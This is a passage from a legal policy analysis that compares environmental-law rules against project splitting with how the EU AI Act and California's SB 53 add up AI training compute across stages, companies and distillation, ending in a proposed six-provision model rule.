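The two rules would work better together, with effects determining whether the combined project needs an assessment and intent determining the penalty. The CJEU came some way towards this in Corridonia, where the companies' honest attempt to get an assessment counted in their favour only on the question of how to repair the breach. A legislator that adopted only the Chilean prohibition would leave accidental splitting without a remedy, unless another rule covered it.

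### Sending the decision back in the United States

An American court that finds unlawful segmentation normally sends the decision back to the agency, which must redo its review. The court may also cancel the permit in the meantime. This choice matters more to the developer than the finding itself, because a developer that loses its permit may have to stop until the agency decides again, while one that keeps it can usually continue building or operating during the new review.

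The D.C. Circuit set out its test for cancelling an agency's decision in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The court weighs how serious the agency's error is, including how likely the agency is to reach the same decision again, against the disruption that cancelling would cause. *Seven County* made cancellation less likely, since a court need not cancel a project's approval over a flawed impact statement unless the agency might refuse the project after further study.

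The environmental groups won their legal challenge to the four gas pipeline upgrades, and the court sent the matter back to FERC for more analysis of segmentation and cumulative effects. By then, the company had cleared forest and laid most of the pipe, and more analysis could not undo the clearing.

NEPA also has no equivalent of the daily penalty on Ireland. Its enforcement depends on objectors who sue in time, whereas European authorities have a continuing duty to repair the breach themselves. When an American court leaves the permit in place, the agency bears most of the burden of the remedy. That gives the agency some reason to define projects properly, but a developer gains by getting a quick, narrow review and starting work at once. The disruption test adds to this incentive, because each mile of pipe the company lays before the judgment makes cancelling the permit more disruptive.

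## How do AI laws count computing power used in stages?

In staged training, a company trains an AI model in several runs, each starting from the result of the one before. If a law compared each run with its threshold separately, the company could avoid the law by dividing the work, as a developer can by splitting a quarry into smaller projects. The European Union and California both use definitions that add the stages together when one company carries out all of them. Their rules are much less clear when several companies each do part of the training.

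### Why laws use training compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Regulators count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. During training, computers process a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute increases with the size of the model and the number of examples.

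*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for regulating AI models by the amount of computing power, or compute, used to train them. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the computers, may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

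Compute is still an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less compute, and some models now improve their answers by using more compute after training, when they respond to a question. The study therefore recommends using a compute threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it regularly. It also warns that companies update their models so often that it has become hard to tell a new model from a modified one. When training happens in stages, that distinction determines which runs a regulator can add together.

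### What the EU treats as one model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

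Under the assumptions in the Commission's examples, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take just over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations. A company could easily divide that work into several shorter runs.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dividing the work into stages would not lower a model's computing total. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities from a large body of data. Any later development by the provider counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. So does work done on the provider's behalf by somebody else, such as a contractor hired for the last stage.

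The Commission chose this broad definition because developers refine, compress and merge models in ways that leave no obvious point where one ends and another begins. A company therefore can't restart the count by giving an updated model a new version number. The count also has no time limit, so a company that trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 10^24 a year on updates would pass the threshold in the fifth year of updates.

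The Act allows a provider to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the threshold. The provider of an ageing model should have a good case, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The provider has to produce the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court may have to decide whether training after release counts. A recital to the Act describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that the count stops when the model is released. The Commission expects providers to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle. That makes more sense if the aim is to regulate the model people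 are using, but the recital's wording gives the provider's argument some support.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, according to the official page. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, has caused some confusion about whether this text is still current, because it refers to guidelines published on 18 July 2026 and elsewhere to guidelines issued on 28 April 2026. The July date probably has the wrong year, since what the firm describes, including the compute criterion and the exemptions for open-source models, matches the 2025 text. The firm mentions no change to how compute from different stages is added together.

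### Which computation counts

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then gives examples on both sides:

| Computation | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| Training that directly changes the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
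| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training | No |
| Evaluating the model or testing it for weaknesses | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | No |

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model produces. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, since it needed them all to select the ten.

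The rule on existing weights matters most for staged training. Suppose a company calls its first run an experiment and claims that the model's lifecycle began only with the second. If the second run starts from the first run's weights, the first run's compute still counts. To reset the count to zero, the company has to discard those weights and train a new model from scratch. It can keep what its engineers learned, but it loses the benefit of the earlier computation, and reusing that computation is the main reason to train in stages.

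Developers can keep more of that benefit through distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "parent". Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Producing its answers takes another 10^24, and training the student on them takes 4 × 10^24. The student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although its parent's training used five times the threshold.

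If the company also sells the parent in the EU, the Act's duties apply to it. It is less clear whether they apply if the company never releases the parent. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for other people, and using the parent to teach the student might be such a process. But the company could plausibly argue that the parent falls under the Act's exclusion for models used for research and development before they reach the market.

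There is a reasonable case for leaving out the parent's training compute. One parent can be used to train dozens of students, some of them tiny, and adding its full compute to each would put a small translation model in the same class as the most powerful systems. But counting none of it goes to the other extreme. The Commission can still designate a student below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it has to decide this for each model, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

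Erben, Negele and colleagues had proposed a similar structure, which would count by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a deployed model, and allow specific exclusions based on clear criteria. Counting by default suits a field where methods change quickly, because a new kind of training stage counts until somebody excludes it. If the law used a closed list of training methods instead, a developer could leave out the new stage until somebody amended the list.

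The drawback is that providers can't always be sure of their totals. The study acknowledges that companies disclose little about how they train, so much of its advice relies on limited data and informal conversations with their employees. It adds that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Any list of exclusions will need frequent revision for the same reason, and the Commission says its own list may change.

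### Four stages and one total

Consider a language model with 100 billion parameters. The Commission accepts a standard approximation for many models of this kind:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes in training. If the company trains the model on 10 trillion tokens, the first stage takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It then trains the same model in three more stages:

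| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on general text | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Further training on scientific text and code | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Training on long documents | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning for particular tasks | 1 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The largest stage reaches only 60% of the threshold, but the total exceeds it by 5%, so the Act presumes that the finished model has high-impact capabilities. The last stage takes the total over the threshold, although it is the smallest.

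The company may have to notify the Commission long before then. It must estimate its cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts, on the reasoning that developers of such models reserve their computers well in advance. If it has planned all four stages, it knows the total will exceed 10^25 and has two weeks to notify. Erben, Negele and colleagues also proposed notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training.

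If the company plans only three stages, it expects a total of 9.5 × 10^24 and need not notify at the start. But it has to keep monitoring, and the two-week notification period begins once it becomes reasonably foreseeable that a fourth stage will take the total over the threshold. Keeping the later stages vague helps some developers in English planning law, but it would only delay notification under this rule, because the earlier stages still count toward the total.

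Measurement error matters when a total is this close to the threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30%. For a true total of 1.05 × 10^25, an estimate as low as 8.1 × 10^24 would be within that margin. Two honest companies could therefore train identical models and reach different conclusions about whether they had to notify. Staged training makes this more likely, since each stage adds uncertainty and a company may have to combine records from different teams and types of chip. The provider must document its method and assumptions, so an authority can at least check whether a low estimate was reasonable.

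Checking is harder if the company leaves out a whole stage. An authority can estimate a declared run's compute from the hardware and from the model's design, then see whether the results agree, but this does little to reveal undeclared runs. For undeclared runs, the study discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

### When another company carries out a later stage

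Many companies build on models that others have trained. The Commission calls a company that does this independently a downstream modifier. A downstream modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission set this minimum so that not every firm that adapts a model to customer service or legal research would take on a provider's duties.

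The one-third rule is an indicator of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation. A fixed FLOP limit would cover a minor adjustment to a very large model but not a thorough rebuilding of a small one.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is classified as posing systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose. A modifier gains no advantage from not knowing the original compute. For example, if the original was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows this has a limit of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 60 times the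 fixed limit that would otherwise apply.

The original provider can't use the rule to claim that a big later stage created a new model whose computing power is counted from zero. The rule applies only to downstream actors, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with an earlier version. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, it can be hard to tell which of them is modifying it. The Commission would decide this case by case, and considers control over the weights an important factor.

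If the original model already posed systemic risk, a modifier that uses more than one third of the original's training compute takes on the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission. The guidelines contain no express rule for modifications that bring a model from below 10^25 FLOP to above it. For example, if the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 3 × 10^24, the addition is 37.5% of the original, so the company becomes a provider, and the combined total is 1.1 × 10^25.

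The better reading is that the first 8 × 10^24 operations count. The Commission's rule on existing weights requires a developer to include the computation behind any weights it starts from, and makes no exception for weights that somebody else trained. The Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but that limit concerns what the modifier has to document, such as the new training data, and does not exclude the earlier compute from the total.

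The gap opens when each modifier stays within a third. Take the same four stages as before, but suppose that a different company carries out each one independently:

| Company | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the first model | Share of the model it received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First developer | 6 × 10^24 | – | – |
| First modifier | 2 × 10^24 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Second modifier | 1.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 19% |
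| Third modifier | 1 × 10^24 | 17% | 11% |

The first modifier adds exactly a third of the original model's training compute, but the indicative rule requires more than a third. None of the three modifiers therefore becomes a provider, whichever earlier model its added compute is compared with. The first developer trained its model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and is not responsible for what independent companies do with it. Training the final model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, yet no company clearly has to notify the Commission.

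The choice of comparison would matter with other figures. Suppose the first modifier adds 1.9 × 10^24 and another company then adds 2.6 × 10^24. The second addition is 43% of the first model but 33% of the model the company received, just under the limit. The guidelines refer to "the original model" but don't explain which model that is in a chain of modifications. They also don't address one company that makes two modifications of 25% each. Treating those separately would defeat the purpose of the rule, since a single modification of their combined size would make the company a provider.

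The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms from investigating the history of every model they adapt. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and stated in the guidelines that few modifications would currently qualify. Chains of companies that each add 20% or 30% more compute to a model costing millions to train are probably rare too. But the rule is meant for a future in which modifiers use more compute, and such chains would then become more common. The Commission could still argue that a modification below a third had changed the model significantly, because the number is only an indicator. The Joint Research Centre's collection of studies includes another approach, which would classify modified models as new based on changes in their behaviour. This would avoid counting compute but require testing the models.

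### Whose training counts in California

California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in CounselStack, a legal database. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

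The four stages above would total only about a tenth of this threshold. If each were ten times larger, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the model would qualify. As in the EU, a single developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

The statute also counts planned stages. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has begun training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. A company that starts the first run with firm plans for the other three is therefore covered. One that decides on the fourth stage later is covered from that point, since the definition includes subsequent modifications. Until the computation has taken place, an authority would need internal plans or budgets to prove the company's intention, as Chile's regulator does when it investigates project splitting.

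California's wording is harder to apply when two companies are involved. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with another 3 × 10^25. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and doesn't require the same developer to have carried it out, so the resulting model, at 1.1 × 10^26, seems to be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the second company has used only 3 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, the frontier model would have no frontier developer to carry out the law's duties.

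The second company's opponents could answer that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to how compute is counted for a frontier model, which includes the original run. The company would then be responsible for the full 1.1 × 10^26. This reading is possible, but it stretches "has used" to cover computation that somebody else paid for and completed before the company was involved.

SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together when deciding whether a frontier developer is a "large" one, with more than $500 million a year, but its definition of a frontier developer mentions only "a person" and not its affiliates. A corporate group could try to have one subsidiary carry out the first run and another the rest, much as two subsidiaries of one group held the two halves of the Karnataka hydropower scheme. A court might well disregard this split, particularly if the parent company planned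 and paid for both runs. The EU's wording addresses the problem more directly, because work done on the provider's behalf counts whoever performs it.

California also has no list like the Commission's for synthetic data, auxiliary models or distillation. Training a student model from scratch on a parent model's answers does not modify the parent, so the compute used to train the parent probably doesn't count. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate the answers counts, since it might be part of the computing "for" the student's original training run.

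An earlier California bill, SB 1047, instead set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The fine-tuning rule applied only if the starting model was already above the 10^26 threshold, so it would not have covered a model that crossed that threshold through several companies' modifications. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

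New York's legislature went further on distillation. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, covered a student model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. The student did not also have to reach a set amount of compute, so there was no need to decide how much of the parent model's training to add to its total. Legislators later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

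## Which environmental tests would work for staged AI training?

The EU and California already add up the computation from all training stages when a single developer carries them out. Their rules have gaps when an affiliate or an unrelated company continues the training, or when a developer benefits from earlier computation without reusing the weights. Environmental law has several tests for similar gaps, but most of them work differently for AI models.

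No published work seems to apply these tests to AI training, and no court or regulator has endorsed doing so. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) discusses both environmental law and the AI Act, but its subject is AI's own environmental footprint. The nearest parallel comes from finance. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares split training runs to "transaction structuring", in which people break up a large payment to avoid a reporting requirement.

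### Functional dependence and independent utility

A training stage that starts from existing weights cannot happen without them, no matter who owns them or how old they are. A developer therefore can't make the stages independent by setting up a new company or waiting a few years, so a functional dependence test would cover every case of staged training in the ordinary sense.

Unfortunately, a test based on dependence would also cover almost everything else. A hobbyist who adapts an open model to write recipes depends on its weights as completely as a company that doubles its training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than a million at the end of 2024. Over 80,000 of them were modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Fine-tuning typically takes less than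 1% of the computation used in pre-training. English judges can give dependence a lot of weight because few buildings are useless without one another, but most AI models depend on an earlier one.

The test also misses distillation, because the student model does not start from its parent's weights. A legislator could extend the test to cover training on the parent's answers, but then any model trained on web pages that contain a chatbot's text would arguably depend on that chatbot.

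The independent utility test has the opposite problem. Most intermediate models are useful on their own, like the first half of a quarry. A company could sell a model after pre-training and a little fine-tuning, so a court applying this test would usually treat the next stage as separate. Under a stricter version, the court would ask whether a sensible company would have paid for the first stage alone. That would cover a run that stops early and produces a model worse than free ones, but a developer could get around it by releasing each intermediate model and finding some customers.

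The test is also unsuitable for AI, because a finished model retains much of what it learned in every earlier stage, whether or not the earlier versions were useful. Two roads that are each useful, by contrast, may have largely separate effects, which is a good reason to assess them separately.

### Common control

A common-control test would cover a developer that resumes its own training. It would also cover an affiliate that resumes the developer's training if the law treats a corporate group as one developer, which California's law doesn't clearly do. A useful definition would also include contractors and companies that follow a joint plan, since two firms can agree to train a model in turns without either owning the other.

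An AI law should add computation together only when it contributed to the same model. Control by the same company is not enough by itself. Suppose a company trains two unrelated models, one for text and one for weather forecasts, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each. The company has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the EU's threshold, but neither model has the capabilities one would expect from that much training. Two pig farms with the same owner may pollute the same river, but the two models have no combined effect of that kind.

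A rule based only on control would also miss a series of independent companies, as Ireland's forestry threshold missed neighbouring planters.

### Look-back periods

The practical reasons to stop counting old building works are much weaker for AI. A developer that starts from a five-year-old model still benefits from its training. AI training also has no real equivalent of an unused permit, because planned computation contributes nothing until someone performs it.

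A look-back period would also let developers avoid the threshold by waiting. With a one-year limit, a developer could train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, wait 13 months, and add another 8 × 10^24 while the counted total stayed below 10^25. Few leading AI companies would do this deliberately, because their competitors would keep improving while they waited. But the limit would also exempt developers that returned to an old model for other reasons.

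The best argument for a look-back is that a small update to a model that has fallen far behind the most capable ones shouldn't bring heavy duties. A law can prevent that by letting the developer contest the result, as the AI Act does. Deleting the old computation from the total would be less accurate, because the update might have made the model very capable.

A time limit is more useful for assessing future training. Erben and colleagues point out that some developers may move to continuous training, where runs have no clear start or end. They suggest requiring notification when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period.

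### Minimum shares

Unless the test sets a minimum for further training, all 80,000 modified Llama models would need examination. The European Commission's guidelines set the minimum at a third of the original model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose 15%, and would count later training above that level whether it is done all at once or in stages.

They calculate this from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's compute to its test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In the data they use, random variation in the loss is about 1%. They therefore look for a 2% reduction, which would be unlikely to occur by chance. According to the formula, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the developer must multiply its compute by:

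0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. This threshold has a clearer basis than the EU's one third, but it shows only when extra general training has a detectable effect. It doesn't show when that effect becomes dangerous, or how much a different kind of training would achieve.

Some later stages improve a model far more than the formula predicts. The first two examples below come from a 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. Erben and colleagues report the third.

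| Later training | Share of original compute | Change in test score | Above 15%? | Above a third? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o1-high, probably based on GPT-4o | Probably under 10% | 48% to 77% on science questions | No | No |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | About 20% | 10% to 71% on competition mathematics | Yes | No |
| A small model with 1.3 billion parameters | About 2% | 45% to 68% on a standard mathematics test | No | No |

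OpenAI has not published the compute for o1-high, so the first share is an estimate. Part of the gain also came from letting the model reason longer when it answered. The scores come from particular tests, and a model can improve a lot at mathematics without improving as much at everything else. Even so, no reasonable minimum share would cover all three models and still exempt ordinary fine-tuning. A minimum share can reduce the number of cases a regulator must examine, but some important cases will fall below it.

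Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their 15% test would affect only large organisations, since training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million and 15% of that is $15 million. The argument is weaker at the EU's lower threshold. At the same price per operation, adding 15% more compute to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would cost only about $1.2 million, which a medium-sized firm could afford.

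### Declaring the whole plan in advance

A developer that declares all its stages at the start gives the regulator time to prepare. Erben and colleagues recommend one notice when the company has decided how much compute to allocate, another when training ends, and a third when the model is final. The first notice states the planned chips, training time and amount of data, but it can't include test results, because the model does not exist yet.

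Declaration works for developers that have a plan and are willing to disclose it. It would not cover a company that decides to add a stage because its last model sold well, or an independent company that downloads the weights later. It could also encourage vague plans, as it does in English and Californian planning law. Developers would have a reason to be specific if one declaration could replace separate notices for each stage.

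Exempting declared stages from assessment would be riskier. The AI Act has a rule of this kind for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider whether a similar rule could work for general-purpose models. A provider would have to show in advance how far a given amount of later training could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method for this and doubt that one will appear soon.

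A builder can usually tell an authority how large phase two will be and roughly how much traffic it will cause, whereas an AI developer can state the size of its next stage but is much less certain about the effects. A declaration should therefore make the first notice due earlier without exempting later stages from testing.

### A power to designate models below the threshold

The AI Act's power to designate a model below the threshold resembles case-by-case screening in environmental law. Such screening is the only one of these tests that could reach all the models that counting compute misses, including student models trained by distillation, models improved by later stages that are effective but use little compute, and models that many independent companies have improved one after another.

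The weakness is that an authority must know about a model before designating it. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would also help find companies that underreport compute, although a high score could just mean that the developer is efficient.

The authority then has to decide how much change is enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the original and modified models' abilities, or their answers to individual questions. They conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and leave policymakers to set the limit. Their method concerns whether a model is new, but a new model can be harmless. For designation, it makes more sense to compare the modified model with the most advanced models than with its own earlier version.

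Designation shouldn't replace the threshold, because developers need to know their duties before they spend millions on training. Having the authority test every candidate would also be slow. The threshold can cover the obvious cases automatically and leave the authority time for the rest.

### Who resumes training after 18 months?

Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Eighteen months later, someone resumes training from its weights and adds 2.4 × 10^24, or 30% of the original amount. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. This table shows whether each test would support adding the two stages together:

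| Test | The same developer | An affiliate | An unrelated firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent utility | No | No | No |
| Common control | Yes | Yes, if the law covers the whole group | No |
| One-year look-back | No | No | No |
| Minimum share of 15% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum share of a third | No | No | No |
| Declaration in advance | If it planned both stages | If the group planned both | No |

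The case for adding the stages together is strongest when the same developer carries out all of them. That developer has the records of the first run, benefits from it, and would have faced the duties had it done all the training at once. Whether it planned the second stage from the start shouldn't affect the total, for the same reason that intent doesn't matter under European environmental law. A minimum share isn't needed either. If one update of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would take the developer over the threshold, so would twelve updates of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and in both cases the developer can track the total itself.

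An affiliate should be treated the same way, because otherwise any developer could avoid the threshold by registering a new company. A subsidiary that the group sells before training resumes is a harder case. If the sale is genuine, the buyer is an unrelated firm, but the seller keeps control in practice if it still pays for the training or has agreed to take the finished model back.

It is fairer to count earlier computation against an AI developer than to count earlier buildings against an unrelated builder. The unrelated firm chose which model to start from, and it gets the results of 8 × 10^24 operations that it would otherwise have to perform. The last farmer in a crowded valley gains nothing from the neighbours' pigs, and so has a stronger objection than the firm to answering for what others did.

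It would still be unfair to hold the firm to a total it can't discover, because the original developer may have published the weights without saying how it trained them. The firm also can't describe the original training data, so its duties should cover only the finished model's abilities and risks and its own part of the training. A small adaptation should bring no duties, so an unrelated firm should have them only if it contributed a minimum share of the total.

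### A short model rule

A legislator could combine the useful parts of these tests in six provisions:

1. A model's training compute includes all computation that produced its weights or the weights it started from, whoever performed it and whenever they did so.
2. A developer that trains a model further has the duties of a provider if the total exceeds the threshold. Work by its affiliates, its contractors and anyone following a joint plan with it counts as its own.
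3. An unrelated developer is exempt if all its additions to a model come to less than 15% of the compute behind the weights it first received.
4. A developer must notify the authority before it starts a stage that it expects to take the total over the threshold. It may declare several stages in one notice, but must test the model after each.
5. Anyone who releases or transfers the weights of a model above a tenth of the threshold must state its training compute.
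6. The authority may designate any other model, including an exempt one, if its capabilities match those of models above the threshold.

**Provision 1** decides what counts by functional dependence, with no look-back period and no exception for useful intermediate models. Erben and colleagues support including the original computation when one company continues another's work, since they would require notification once the original training and the enhancement together will exceed the threshold.

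The provision needs a detailed rule for merged models. When two models share an ancestor, Erben and colleagues would count the shared training once and add the training unique to each. For a model assembled from several existing ones, they suggest counting only the largest, because the combination may have few new abilities. They accept that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

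Provision 1 also doesn't count the compute used to train a distilled model's parent. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer distills a model. But the saving varies a lot. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute for the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving. A single multiplier would overstate the abilities of some distilled models and understate those of others, so the rule relies on designation instead.

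Under **Provision 2**, common control determines who is responsible. Unlike Chile's ban on knowingly splitting a project, the provision doesn't require proof that anyone meant to avoid the law. A regulator could still use evidence of intent when setting a fine.

The 15% figure in **Provision 3** is the most arbitrary number. It has some technical basis and would cover the firm in the example, but a legislator worried about small businesses could choose 20% or 25% and rely more on designation. The comparison uses the weights the developer *first* received, so a firm can't reset its allowance by releasing a new version each month.

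Independent firms could still use the exemption one after another. If each adds just under 15% to the model it receives, five firms can roughly double the total. Counting everyone's additions together would close this gap, but it could make a student who adds the last 0.1% responsible for the whole model. It seems better to accept the gap and let the authority designate the resulting model if it is highly capable.

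**Provision 4** gives developers a small reward for disclosing their plans. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that companies must anticipate which changes to an AI system will bring new duties. A developer that plans its training stages in advance should be able to do this.

**Provision 5** gives later developers the information they need for the other calculations. It applies from a tenth of the threshold because further training by others would rarely bring smaller models up to the threshold. For older models with no published figure, the law would have to accept an estimate.

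Provision 6 corrects the mistakes that come from counting. To limit uncertainty, the law should require published reasons, a deadline, and a chance for the developer to respond. The legislature should also review the threshold regularly, since the rule keeps the count consistent but does not show what the threshold should be.

### Where the analogy fails

Environmental effects accumulate in a place. Thirty gas wells can affect the same groundwater even if their owners have no connection, so an authority can look for other projects within a set distance. AI capabilities pass from one set of weights to the next, wherever the training happens. Two developers that rent computers in the same building may have no effect on each other's models, while developers in Texas and Singapore may work on the same model in turn.

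If a hundred firms start from the same open model, its 8 × 10^24 operations count towards all hundred totals, although the original developer performed them only once. This is reasonable for estimating what each model can do, but it would make no sense for measuring electricity use or other environmental effects, because the same electricity would be counted a hundred times.

Capability does not increase in proportion to compute either. The formula behind the 15% proposal implies that doubling a model's compute reduces its test loss by only about 10%, yet a much smaller amount of reasoning training can make the model far better at mathematics. Environmental harm isn't always proportional to a project's size, but the effects of adding 30 pigs of the same kind are fairly predictable. Adding 30% more training is less predictable because the effects depend heavily on the method.

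Construction sites are also much easier to see than training runs. Residents on Gozo and environmental groups in Spain could notice that applications belonged together, and anyone can count wind turbines. A training run takes place inside a data centre that may be running many other jobs. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large computing clusters that somebody monitors, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting deliberately split training is probably feasible, given enough cooperation from cloud companies. Whistleblowers and published weights may provide some of the evidence that neighbours provide in planning disputes.

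A problem discovered late can also be harder to fix with AI. ESB could shut down the turbines at Derrybrien, but once a developer has published a model's weights, other people have copies and no authority can recall them all. This strengthens the case for notification before a stage begins.

### Is compute still worth counting?

Better rules on splitting are useful only if the threshold identifies the right models. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from late 2024, describes a dilemma. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies unless legislators raise it. But developers also need less and less compute to reach a given capability, so raising the threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Models with 8 billion parameters already matched the original GPT-4 on key tests 18 months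 after its release. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* later made a similar point about DeepSeek, which used far less training compute than big American companies to achieve comparable results.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Epoch AI and its co-authors add that some compute-intensive methods are left out of the compute count, and that a model's abilities depend partly on the tools it can use after release, such as web search.

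*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing laws and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses after training. It suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute when it answers. The model would then fall far below the EU's threshold, however the compute from its training stages was added up.

The usual reply is that a threshold only has to select models for closer examination. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call it a filter that triggers further scrutiny and say it needs a mechanism for updates. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that regulating dangerous abilities directly would require testing every new model for them, which large companies could afford much more easily than small ones. Other possible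 filters, such as the number of users, are often available only after release. Epoch AI also accepts that compute has advantages, such as letting regulators compare companies.

This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a weaker one for keeping the current number, because a threshold that covers too many models doesn't help a regulator decide which to examine first. The EU's figure dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

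Which tests would work for staged training depends largely on how much compute the later stages come to use. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept making large improvements to the same base models with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. If later stages become that large, adding them to the total will matter more, and a minimum-share test will miss fewer important changes. If they still use little compute but become more powerful, counting that compute correctly will achieve little.

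A law that counts only FLOP has much the same flaw as Ireland's peat threshold, which was based only on size. The power to designate smaller models is therefore probably the most important of the six provisions.
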